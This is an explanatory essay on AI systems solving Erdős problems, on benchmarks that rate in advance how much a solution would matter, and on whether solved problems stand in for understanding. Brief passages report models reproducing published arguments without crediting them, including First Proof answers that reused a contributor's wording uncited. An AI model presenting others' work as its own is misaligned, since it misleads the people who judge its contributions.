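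Of the 13 problems that remained, nine already had answers in the literature. Aletheia identified the published solution in five cases. In the other four, it produced its own argument, but people later found an earlier solution. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", since a model might reproduce an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They describe the search for earlier solutions as the longest and hardest part of the project. The number of apparently new solutions kept falling from nine as outside experts, and later the public, examined the results. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives an earlier split of five new solutions and eight known ones.

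The team's experts judged that none of the four new results would make a research paper on its own, and that some are at the level of student exercises, given what mathematicians already know. The most interesting result is the solution to problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. The problem is whether a certain infinite sum of fractions must be irrational when the numbers in the denominators grow extremely fast. Aletheia proved that it must, and human mathematicians working with AI later generalized the result in a full paper.

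Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems were open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. A 1981 paper, for instance, answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors didn't seem to realize that they had settled an Erdős problem. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. The team suspects that people may also have found the four apparently new solutions years ago and not bothered to publish them.

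The other team worked from formal statements. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures contained at the time. The agent works roughly as follows:

1. A language model drafts a proof in Lean, leaving gaps where it doesn't yet have an argument.
2. Lean reports errors, and the model revises the draft.
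3. AlphaProof, the system that competed at the 2024 IMO, tries to fill the gaps or to show that a proposed step is false.
4. Other models rank the drafts, and the agent builds on the more promising ones.

The agent solved nine of the 353 statements, or about 2.5%. Computing cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, excluding the much larger cost of finding out which problems the agent could solve. The agent also found that some problems were worded incorrectly.

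The collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others, so several statements can belong to one problem. Adamczewski and Bloom went through the results and found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

| Problem | What the agent settled | Where that leaves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The main question | Resolved |
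| 26 | A weaker claim by another mathematician, which it disproved | Resolved, since the original claim fails too |
| 741 | Both parts, with one reading of "density" in part (i) | Marked as solved, but another reading is open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

Some of the proofs were substantial. Problem 12 goes back to 1970, and several mathematicians had written about it. But Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their agent still cannot solve most Erdős problems. When it failed, its proof often relied on one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words.

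### When the wording misses the question

Problem 741 has a valid proof that may not answer the intended question. Part (i) starts with a set *A* of whole numbers for which the set of all sums of two members has positive density. Can you split *A* into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density?

The density of a set is, roughly, the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. To measure it, you count how many of the numbers from 1 to *N* are in the set, divide by *N*, and let *N* grow. The set has a natural density only if this share approaches a single value. Numbers whose first digit is 1, for example, make up about five ninths of the numbers up to 1,999 but only one ninth of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these values forever. This set therefore has no natural density, but it has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9.

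Erdős wrote only "density", and the answer depends on which kind is meant. The agent first took it as natural density and disproved the claim. The maintainers then changed the statement to upper density, and the agent proved it. The version with lower density is still open. Problem 125 needed a similar correction, to lower density, and the agent solved the corrected version too.

The flaw in problem 124 made it much too easy. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version without human help, and the news spread quickly. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Feng and colleagues later described the formulation as flawed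 and the solution as a trivial reduction to known results.

Even an exact copy of Erdős's wording can misstate the problem he intended. Problem 75 is about an infinite graph, a network of points joined by lines, that needs uncountably many colors if joined points must have different colors. Bloom's site accurately transcribed the question from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but he had left out a limit on the number of points, which he included in two other papers. Aletheia correctly solved the version without this limit, and the team discovered the omission only by consulting experts.

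Sometimes the person who posed a problem can explain what he meant. Tsoukalas and colleagues also worked on a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Their agent solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green told them that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team then used numerical experiments to find a possible counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that it worked. Nobody can ask Erdős, so Bloom and others have to reconstruct his intentions from his papers.

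Problem 333 was correctly worded but wrongly listed as open. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof and announced that, to the best of his and Price's knowledge, it was the first time a language model had autonomously solved an Erdős problem that people had not. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. The proof was correct, so a proof checker could not have caught the mistake. Barreto admitted it and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

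### Problem 1196

The more mathematically substantial successes came in the spring of 2026. Problem 1196, by Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, concerns the possible size of primitive sets, sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Price, then 23, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, experts had tried and failed to solve it.

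Price has said he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such solutions himself, and others did that work. He became one of eight authors of a paper on the result, along with Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, according to the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that then formalized the paper's main theorems, including results on two related Erdős problems, 164 and 1217. Tao thought the AI's proof had inadvertently revealed a tighter connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, a kind of random process, than anyone had made explicit before. He considered this a contribution well beyond the answer to the problem.

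Price had asked the model only for a solution to a listed problem. The connection became valuable when people who knew both subjects recognized it.

### The unit distance problem

Problem 90 is the strongest case for inherited value. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart.

A 10 by 10 square grid with neighboring points 1 apart has 180 pairs of points at distance 1, or nearly two per point. A finer grid gives more pairs per point. If neighboring points are 1/5 apart, two points are at distance 1 when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point deep inside a large grid then has 12 others at distance 1 instead of 4, so there are almost six pairs per point.

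Other spacings do better still, because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways. With a well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs per point keeps growing as the grid gets larger, though more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points does essentially better than this, and mathematicians generally believed him.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The model used sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The field grew partly out of Kummer's ideal numbers. The grid already involves some number theory, since counting the points at distance 1 means counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares. But according to Quanta, nobody had successfully applied the ideas behind the counterexample to this problem before.

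OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper, in which nine prominent mathematicians assessed the result and streamlined the argument. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the work "really impressive" and the construction intimidating.

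Later mathematics supports these verdicts, which one could otherwise discount a little because they appeared alongside the company's announcement and Tsimerman said in July that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the model's result. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, also used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture.

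That conjecture is about how many different sums and products you get when you add or multiply two members of a finite set. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums (from 2 to 20), but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2 have 19 products and 55 sums. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for any set of *n* members, at least one of the two counts grows almost as fast as *n*². Bloom and his collaborators found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than that. The conjecture for whole numbers is still open.

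Erdős's choice of the unit distance problem contributed a lot to the importance of the result. He had picked a question that is easy to explain and that turned out to be deep, and other mathematicians confirmed his judgment by writing numerous papers about it over the following 80 years. When the counterexample arrived, experts could quickly understand it, simplify it and see where else the ideas might apply. A model that proved an equally hard theorem nobody had asked about would have had no such audience. As with Kummer's work on Fermat's problem, the result had value beyond the answer, and people had to find its further uses.

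We can't tell from this result how often a model can do this. Adamczewski and Bloom include it among the impressive demonstrations that fall short of a systematic study. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten further advances by its then unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

### Famous problems and forgotten ones

Bloom has criticized treating his list as a benchmark. He says the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone had put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. Their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which AI also solved. All three were famous in their fields, and he calls their solution a watershed.

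Others had reached similar conclusions about the early results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that people generally regard the solutions from January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that Erdős problems are mostly individual problems whose solutions won't necessarily have broader implications. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions in their study, except possibly problem 1051. They add that experts have limited time, so a system that clears up neglected questions can still be useful.

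A problem's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that its solution will be valuable. Erdős's interest is some evidence, but he was interested in many things. A large prize, a long record of failed attempts or Bloom's recommendation is much better evidence, but none of these appears in the formal statement.

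## Research benchmarks that rate significance in advance

Some makers of AI benchmarks now require evidence of importance that most entries on Bloom's website lack. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare AI systems under stated conditions. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, has built several benchmarks from unsolved mathematics. A problem qualifies for two of them only if mathematicians vouch that solving it would matter.

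FrontierMath: Open Problems, the earlier of the two, started with a pilot of 14 problems. The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, describes it as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. In experimental science, researchers preregister a hypothesis by publishing it before they collect data, so that they can't adjust it to fit the results. If mathematicians say in advance how important a solution would be, it will be harder for a company to exaggerate the result later or for skeptics to belittle it.

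### Four tiers of notability

According to the announcement and the FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, selection involves these steps:

1. A working mathematician proposes an unsolved problem, usually one they know from their own research and would like to see solved.
2. The contributor rates how notable a solution would be, estimates how many mathematicians have seriously tried, and guesses how long the best-qualified person would need for a 50% chance of success.
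3. An editorial board reviews the problem's notability. The members are Bloom, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis.
4. The problem gets a verifier, a custom program that can check a proposed answer.

The estimated number of mathematicians who had tried each pilot problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100, and the time estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years of full-time work. Contributors generally warned that their time estimates might be no better than noise.

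Each accepted problem belongs to one of four tiers. If more than one seems plausible, Epoch chooses the lower.

| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old, with at least two independent teams having worked on it. It connects to broader questions, but no large research program treats it as a priority. | Construct networks that prove a lower bound on certain Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a pattern becomes unavoidable |
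| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work reached this level, but few people outside the subfield would engage with it. | Construct certain algebraic surfaces with as many singular points as you like |
| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would notice and probably take the time to learn the outline of the solution. | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23 |
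| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. | Give an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that one crossing change would untie it |

The upper three tiers are mostly forecasts of how much attention mathematicians would give a result. A result is a Major Advance if, for example, number theorists would stop to learn how it works. In Misfeldt and Johansen's interviews, mathematicians wanted some assurance that colleagues would find their problems interesting, and Epoch has in effect turned that kind of guess into a written scale. The scale doesn't record whether a result would get attention because it is useful, surprising, or long awaited.

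Epoch has already had to correct some of its advance judgments. The first problem that AI solved came from the lowest tier, according to Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems*. It was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, and Brian chose the tier himself. The conjecture would have been about three years too recent to meet the definition in the table.

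In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable on its own. The problem's page describes an AI-generated solution that people later elaborated. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a problem was always minor or only looks minor once solved. On July 31, Epoch removed a problem about hypergraphs because, in hindsight, it didn't reach the lowest tier. The benchmark had 50 problems after that day's changes.

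### Where the editors disagree

The board members don't fully agree about which problems are interesting. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik calls all the problems interesting and says their variety inspired him. Litt writes that he does not care for some of them, although he is willing to defer to specialists. He thinks solving others would probably introduce important new ideas.

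Bloom claims only that every problem is reasonably difficult and interests "at least some mathematicians". He considers this the best anyone can realistically hope for, because mathematicians, including the three on the board, have widely differing tastes. He expects every reader to find some choices baffling and others obviously right.

If a list can include a problem that a specialist is enthusiastic about but an editor is indifferent to, the list combines many people's tastes. A problem's inclusion then shows that somebody qualified wants the answer, but not that mathematicians in general do.

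Litt also doubts that anyone can fully judge a problem before seeing how it is solved. Solving many of the entries means improving an existing record, which might take a new idea or just more computing power. Epoch expressed similar reservations when it launched the pilot, saying that a solution would be weaker evidence of AI's abilities if an overlooked paper already contained most of it, if people supplied the conceptual part, or if a company ran a search on a supercomputer for a month.

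### What an answer has to look like

To get onto the list, a problem must be interesting and have an answer that a computer can check, so that Epoch can test many AI systems without asking experts to read every attempt. This works when a solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check.

One problem on the list was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid where every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can check a proposed grid quickly, because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill in the grid, a number with more than 134,000 digits, so nobody can find the answer by trying them all.

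In August 2026, Epoch provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited three people and Claude. A verifier can confirm such an answer but can't determine who had the ideas. The same month, Epoch credited humans with solving the M23 problem from the table, because one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously.

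For many questions, a program can check only one of the possible answers. Romik's example is the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. A disproof would meet the benchmark's requirement, since a single zero off the line would be enough and a program could check it. A proof would not qualify, because it has to cover all the zeros and doesn't produce an object for a program to inspect.

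Epoch also wouldn't list the problem of disproving the Riemann hypothesis. It excludes problems that mathematicians generally agree have no solution, and its FAQ gives finding a counterexample to the hypothesis as an example. So one of the most important questions in mathematics can't appear on the list as something to prove or to disprove.

Where experts have no consensus, Epoch accepts the risk that the desired object doesn't exist or is too large to check. It guesses that between 10% and 40% of the listed problems have no solution of the required form.

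### Bloom's 68 conjectures

Bloom wrote in his commentary that he hoped somebody would soon curate a list of formal conjectures with similar care. He then curated one himself for FrontierMath Erdős, choosing 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website. The 68 conjectures cover 65 numbered problems because some problems are split into separate conjectures.

Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a problem qualified only if a human solution would be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field, whether the conjecture was proved or disproved. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty and tried to choose problems that didn't immediately follow from one another. When Erdős's wording could be read as several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

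He admits that the choice is "a very personal and subjective judgement" and that every other mathematician would have made a different list. The selection leans toward topics he and Erdős both like. For example, seven problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where different pairs always have different sums.

A proof checker accepts an answer only if it proves exactly the listed statement or its negation.

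Epoch gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought its total to five:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
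|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the largest number can be in a set whose subsets all have different totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether networks that are almost two-colorable can need infinitely many colors | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many lines force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
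| 571 | How fast the largest network that avoids a given pattern can grow | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In the main run, the two successful attempts cost only $465 together, but the 66 failures cost $300 each, or $19,800. The total was about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per solution. Across all attempts, Epoch spent over $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each.

Neither average is a good estimate of what the next solution will cost. The larger one includes repeated solutions of Problems 74 and 126 and 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. The smaller one is calculated as if failed attempts stopped at $300. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used an older model's, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The price difference is also why Astra's score is 2 and not 3, since its disproof of Problem 1 during the main run cost $405.

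Bloom's choices also show that recognizing an important problem can be much easier than judging its difficulty. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. Under the conjecture, any network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Three separate triangles, for instance, have nine points and nine lines but contain no tree with four points. If the conjecture is true, any network with nine points and ten lines contains both four-point trees.

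Many people had proved special cases, but Astra's proof of the whole conjecture turned out to be what Bloom calls "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the *n* points of the network in some order, and count how many of the others are joined to the one that comes first. Add up these counts over all possible orders.
2. Each of the *m* lines joins two points, and each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders, so the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
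3. Now suppose that the network doesn't contain some tree with *k* points. An argument by induction, which is the main work of the proof, shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!.
4. Together these give *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree.

Bloom had warned that some of his problems might have surprisingly simple solutions. The short proof doesn't make the conjecture less important, but it makes a long record of failed attempts weaker evidence that a problem needs difficult new ideas.

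By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. This count isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, because the solutions didn't come under a common budget and some may owe a lot to people. Still, Bloom had fixed the list in August, before anyone knew which problems would be solved. According to Epoch AI, he had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber by then.

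Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath*, its overview of the Open Problems benchmark, that a curated set can supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions. Bloom's list now provides one for results from outside Epoch too. Anyone who announces a solution to a listed problem also draws attention to those still unsolved.

### How other benchmarks choose problems

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), also from Epoch, is a benchmark that selects much less strictly for importance. It uses 492 conjectures recorded in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), drawn from a collection by Tsoukalas and colleagues. They started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Google's Gemini to select 500 that were interesting, not trivial, not famous and suitable for automated proof. An AI agent then translated the conjectures into Lean.

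Adamczewski describes the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain. Volunteer editors screen what enters the encyclopedia, but most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492, or 30%. Even if every failed attempt used its full budget, the average cost per solution was about $130, compared with roughly $10,000 on Bloom's list. Those two figures involve different models, but some models were tested on both sets of problems. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 43% or 44% of a random sample of 100 OEIS conjectures, at up to $200 per conjecture, but solved nothing on Bloom's list, with a higher budget and a similar requirement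 for a Lean proof.

These results show that a score on "open problems" means little unless you know who chose the problems and what they were looking for. They are not evidence that important problems are always harder, because Bloom selected for difficulty as well as interest, and Tsoukalas and colleagues told Gemini to avoid famous problems.

HorizonMath has a looser test of significance. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, require each problem to come from the mathematical literature or active research rather than be invented for the benchmark. AI agents compiled a long list of candidates, and human experts narrowed it. The current version has 113 problems, including ten already solved ones used for calibration. The rest call for an exact formula, an improvement on a published record, or an object that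 nobody has found.

An entry can meet this standard even if hardly anyone was waiting for the answer. One problem is to find an exact formula for an integral from a 2024 paper about spinors, objects used in physics. The paper derives the integral but gives no simpler formula. GPT-5.4 Pro found one that matches the integral's value to 140 digits. This agreement is strong evidence that the formula is correct but does not prove it, and the benchmark does not require a proof.

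Wang and colleagues also grade problems by how hard they seem, from solvable with known techniques to requiring a major breakthrough. The best system, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 13 problems. Six of these had been unsolved, and none of those six was in the hardest grade.

First Proof's organizers ask colleagues for problems that came up in their research and that they have solved but not published. In the first round, 11 mathematicians supplied ten questions and encrypted the answers. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* describes the questions as lemmas, small theorems proved on the way to a larger result. A lemma is valuable mainly for what it helps to prove, so these problems are useful to somebody even if they would never appear on a list of famous questions.

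*First Proof* (2026) did not specify a formal grading scheme. According to Harvard FAS, some of the AI answers were nearly impossible to vet, so the organizers ran the next round themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each contributor wrote a statement in advance about what was new in their solution, how it worked and how hard the problem had been. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, for example, described the key observation in their solution as more of "a nice note" than a breakthrough.

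These statements come close to recording why a problem is worth solving, but they can also give away the answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later test of another AI system on First Proof problems that, for this reason, omitted the statements and gave the system only the question. People who read the results can still learn why the contributor cared about the problem.

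Four AI systems attempted the ten problems. Two or three referees read each answer and gave most weight to correctness, but also assessed novelty, exposition and citations. They chose one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or rejection. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed by receiving one of the top two ratings. The best single system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

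Novelty and exposition had less influence on the grades than this procedure suggests. The organizers told referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible answer below "minor revisions", even if its exposition or citations were bad, so such an answer always passed. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting the contributor's own published proof of a related result. Several answers reused his wording and labels without citing him, which the organizers say would count as plagiarism in a human submission. On Problem 5, one system found a new approach that impressed the referees. The referees' reports record these differences in originality, which a count of passing grades omits.

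The third round, published on October 14, 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates other models, passed nine, GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the other three systems passed four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining these results with the previous round's, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. This scoring accounts for the time experts lose reading wrong proofs. Siege declined to answer five problems and got zero for each.

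### What checkability removes

All these benchmarks require a problem to be interesting and its answers to be practical to check. The knot problem that illustrated the Breakthrough tier met Epoch's highest standard of interest, but Epoch removed it in July 2026 because the verifier could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

| Benchmark | Evidence that a problem is interesting | How answers are checked | What the format leaves out |
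|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Contributor's rating and board review | A custom program | Most proofs of general statements, proofs that no such object exists, and objects too large to check |
| HorizonMath | Appearance in the literature or active research | Numerical comparison or a custom program | Questions whose answer is a proof |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom's judgment | Lean | Questions that Lean's library can't readily express, and results that only relate the conjecture to another open problem |
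| OEIS Open | Encyclopedia editors and Gemini's selection | Lean | The same, and famous conjectures |
| First Proof | A need in the contributor's research | Expert referees | Problems that nobody has solved, and those with long solutions |

The effect on fields is clearest in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which leans toward combinatorics and number theory. Other areas appear mainly through their more discrete topics, such as knots in topology. First Proof relies on human readers and covers a wider range of fields. Its second round included problems on von Neumann algebras, the geometry of four-dimensional boxes, and random processes that evolve in space and time. The problem on random processes asks for a proof that a certain equation has at most one long-term equilibrium, and a system can't prove that by producing an object for a program to test.

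Lean can handle general statements, but its limits depend on what its library already contains. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that the library lacked. A model that found this argument with a $300 budget would probably have scored zero. Lean benchmarks therefore favor problems whose solutions use well-formalized mathematics, and nobody can be sure in advance which problems those are.

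Adamczewski and Bloom also mention a kind of success that their format doesn't count. If a system showed that an Erdős conjecture would imply the 3x + 1 conjecture, mathematicians would often accept that as the final result on the Erdős conjecture for the time being, because the implication explains why nobody can prove the conjecture yet. The benchmark would record a failure, since the system would have neither proved nor disproved the Erdős conjecture.

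None of the lists includes the most open-ended work, such as developing a theory or finding a better definition. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring a system's ability to do this work or to find good conjectures.

Epoch acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at problems that a program can check, in which case progress on its benchmark would exaggerate AI's progress in the rest of mathematics. The results from Bloom's list count somewhat against this. Four of the five problems that Astra solved required arguments about every network or every finite set of numbers, which a program could not have checked by inspecting one example. Wang and colleagues also cite an August 2026 result in which an unreleased Claude model proved that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line.

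*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a blog post from December 2026 (djbinder, 2026), reports that the Riemann hypothesis "fell" on November 20 to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models. One blog post is thin evidence for such a claim. If "fell" refers to a proof, and the proof holds up, AI will have helped answer a question that Romik used as an example of what his own benchmark could never include.

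Even if AI can do mathematics that programs can't easily check, developers have practical reasons to concentrate on mathematics that programs can check. Thirty experts had to read 39 answers in First Proof's second round, and every new system requires more of their time. A program can grade thousands of attempts with little human effort, so its grades are much easier to use as a reward in training. A system trained this way learns what people value only from interesting questions that a program can check. It gets no reward for working on other questions, whether people left them off the list because they didn't care about the answers or because they had no program to check them.

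## Is solving the listed problem a good proxy for understanding?

Even when a listed problem is important and its wording is right, a correct answer may not give people what they wanted when they listed it. Fermat's assertion and the three-body problem were valuable mainly for what mathematicians developed while working on them. If an AI system delivers only the answer, that benefit may never arrive. Many mathematicians raised this objection in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies were announcing solutions to famous problems after a few days of work. The argument goes like this:

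1. People list a problem partly because they expect work on it to produce methods, concepts and trained mathematicians.
2. Until recently, hardly anyone could solve a hard problem without doing that work, so a solution was good evidence of the other benefits.
3. An AI system can now find a solution without any person doing the work.
4. So a solution no longer shows that the other benefits have arrived.

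In this argument, a solved problem is a proxy, something measurable that people pursue in place of the goal it usually accompanies. Suppose a teacher wants her pupils to learn long division, so she sets 20 exercises and counts the right answers. While the pupils have only pencil and paper, the count is a good proxy, because they can hardly get all 20 right without learning to divide. Once they have calculators, they all get 20 right whether or not they have learned to divide.

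The comparison is imperfect because the teacher already knew the answers, whereas mathematicians also want to know the answer to an open problem, so even a bare answer is worth something to them. People disagree about how much of the value of solving a problem lies in the answer, and whether getting the answer early makes the rest of that value harder to obtain.

### Thurston's warning

The best-known earlier version of this argument is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston, a geometer and Fields medalist, preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and thought it was a mistake to describe their work as proving theorems.

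One of Thurston's examples was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people still wanted a proof they could understand, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

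Thurston also used the derivative to explain what he meant by understanding. You can think of a derivative as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as the result of applying rules to symbols. A mathematician who knows all of these can do much more than one who knows only the formal definition. Thurston observed that the differences between these ways of thinking tend to disappear when people translate them into precise definitions. If so, a proof written for a program to check is unlikely to show them.

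Thurston had also seen that solving problems too fast can drive people out of a field. Early in his career, he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers, somewhat like the pages of a closed book. He proved the main theorems so quickly that within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Some advised others not to enter it because he was "cleaning it out".

When mathematicians left foliation theory after William Thurston's early results, he didn't think the subject was exhausted. He blamed his papers, which were hard to read for anyone without his background, and his own assumption that people wanted answers. He decided that they wanted to understand the subject themselves. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas and left more theorems for others to prove, and that field flourished.

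This is one man's account of his own career, and people leave fields for many reasons. But no machine was involved, so the problem is not unique to AI. An expert who produces theorems faster than colleagues can understand them may discourage the work that would have made the theorems useful.

Many people now share Thurston's view. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* uses another line from Thurston as its epigraph: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems, proofs and refutations as the residue.

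### The Navier–Stokes claim

The dispute became urgent on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity and *f* is an outside force. The left side is the fluid's acceleration. The question is whether a motion that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time.

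The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Statements A and B say that without an outside force, a smooth flow always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that some smooth flow, pushed by some smooth force, breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

Solving the equation for *f* shows roughly why the problem is hard. For any flow you choose, the equation gives the force needed to produce it. But if the flow's speed becomes infinite, the force usually does too, and then the example doesn't count. The task is to find a flow for which the large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. According to OpenAI, its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite.

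A fluid at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, so the force is essential to this example. Whether an unforced fluid can break down is still open. Clay's curators accepted the forced version in advance, so it would be unfair to call it a loophole, but it may not be the version people most want to understand. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, explains in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that a singularity near a boundary may be due to the boundary, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". A skeptic could likewise say that a singularity in a forced fluid may be due to the force.

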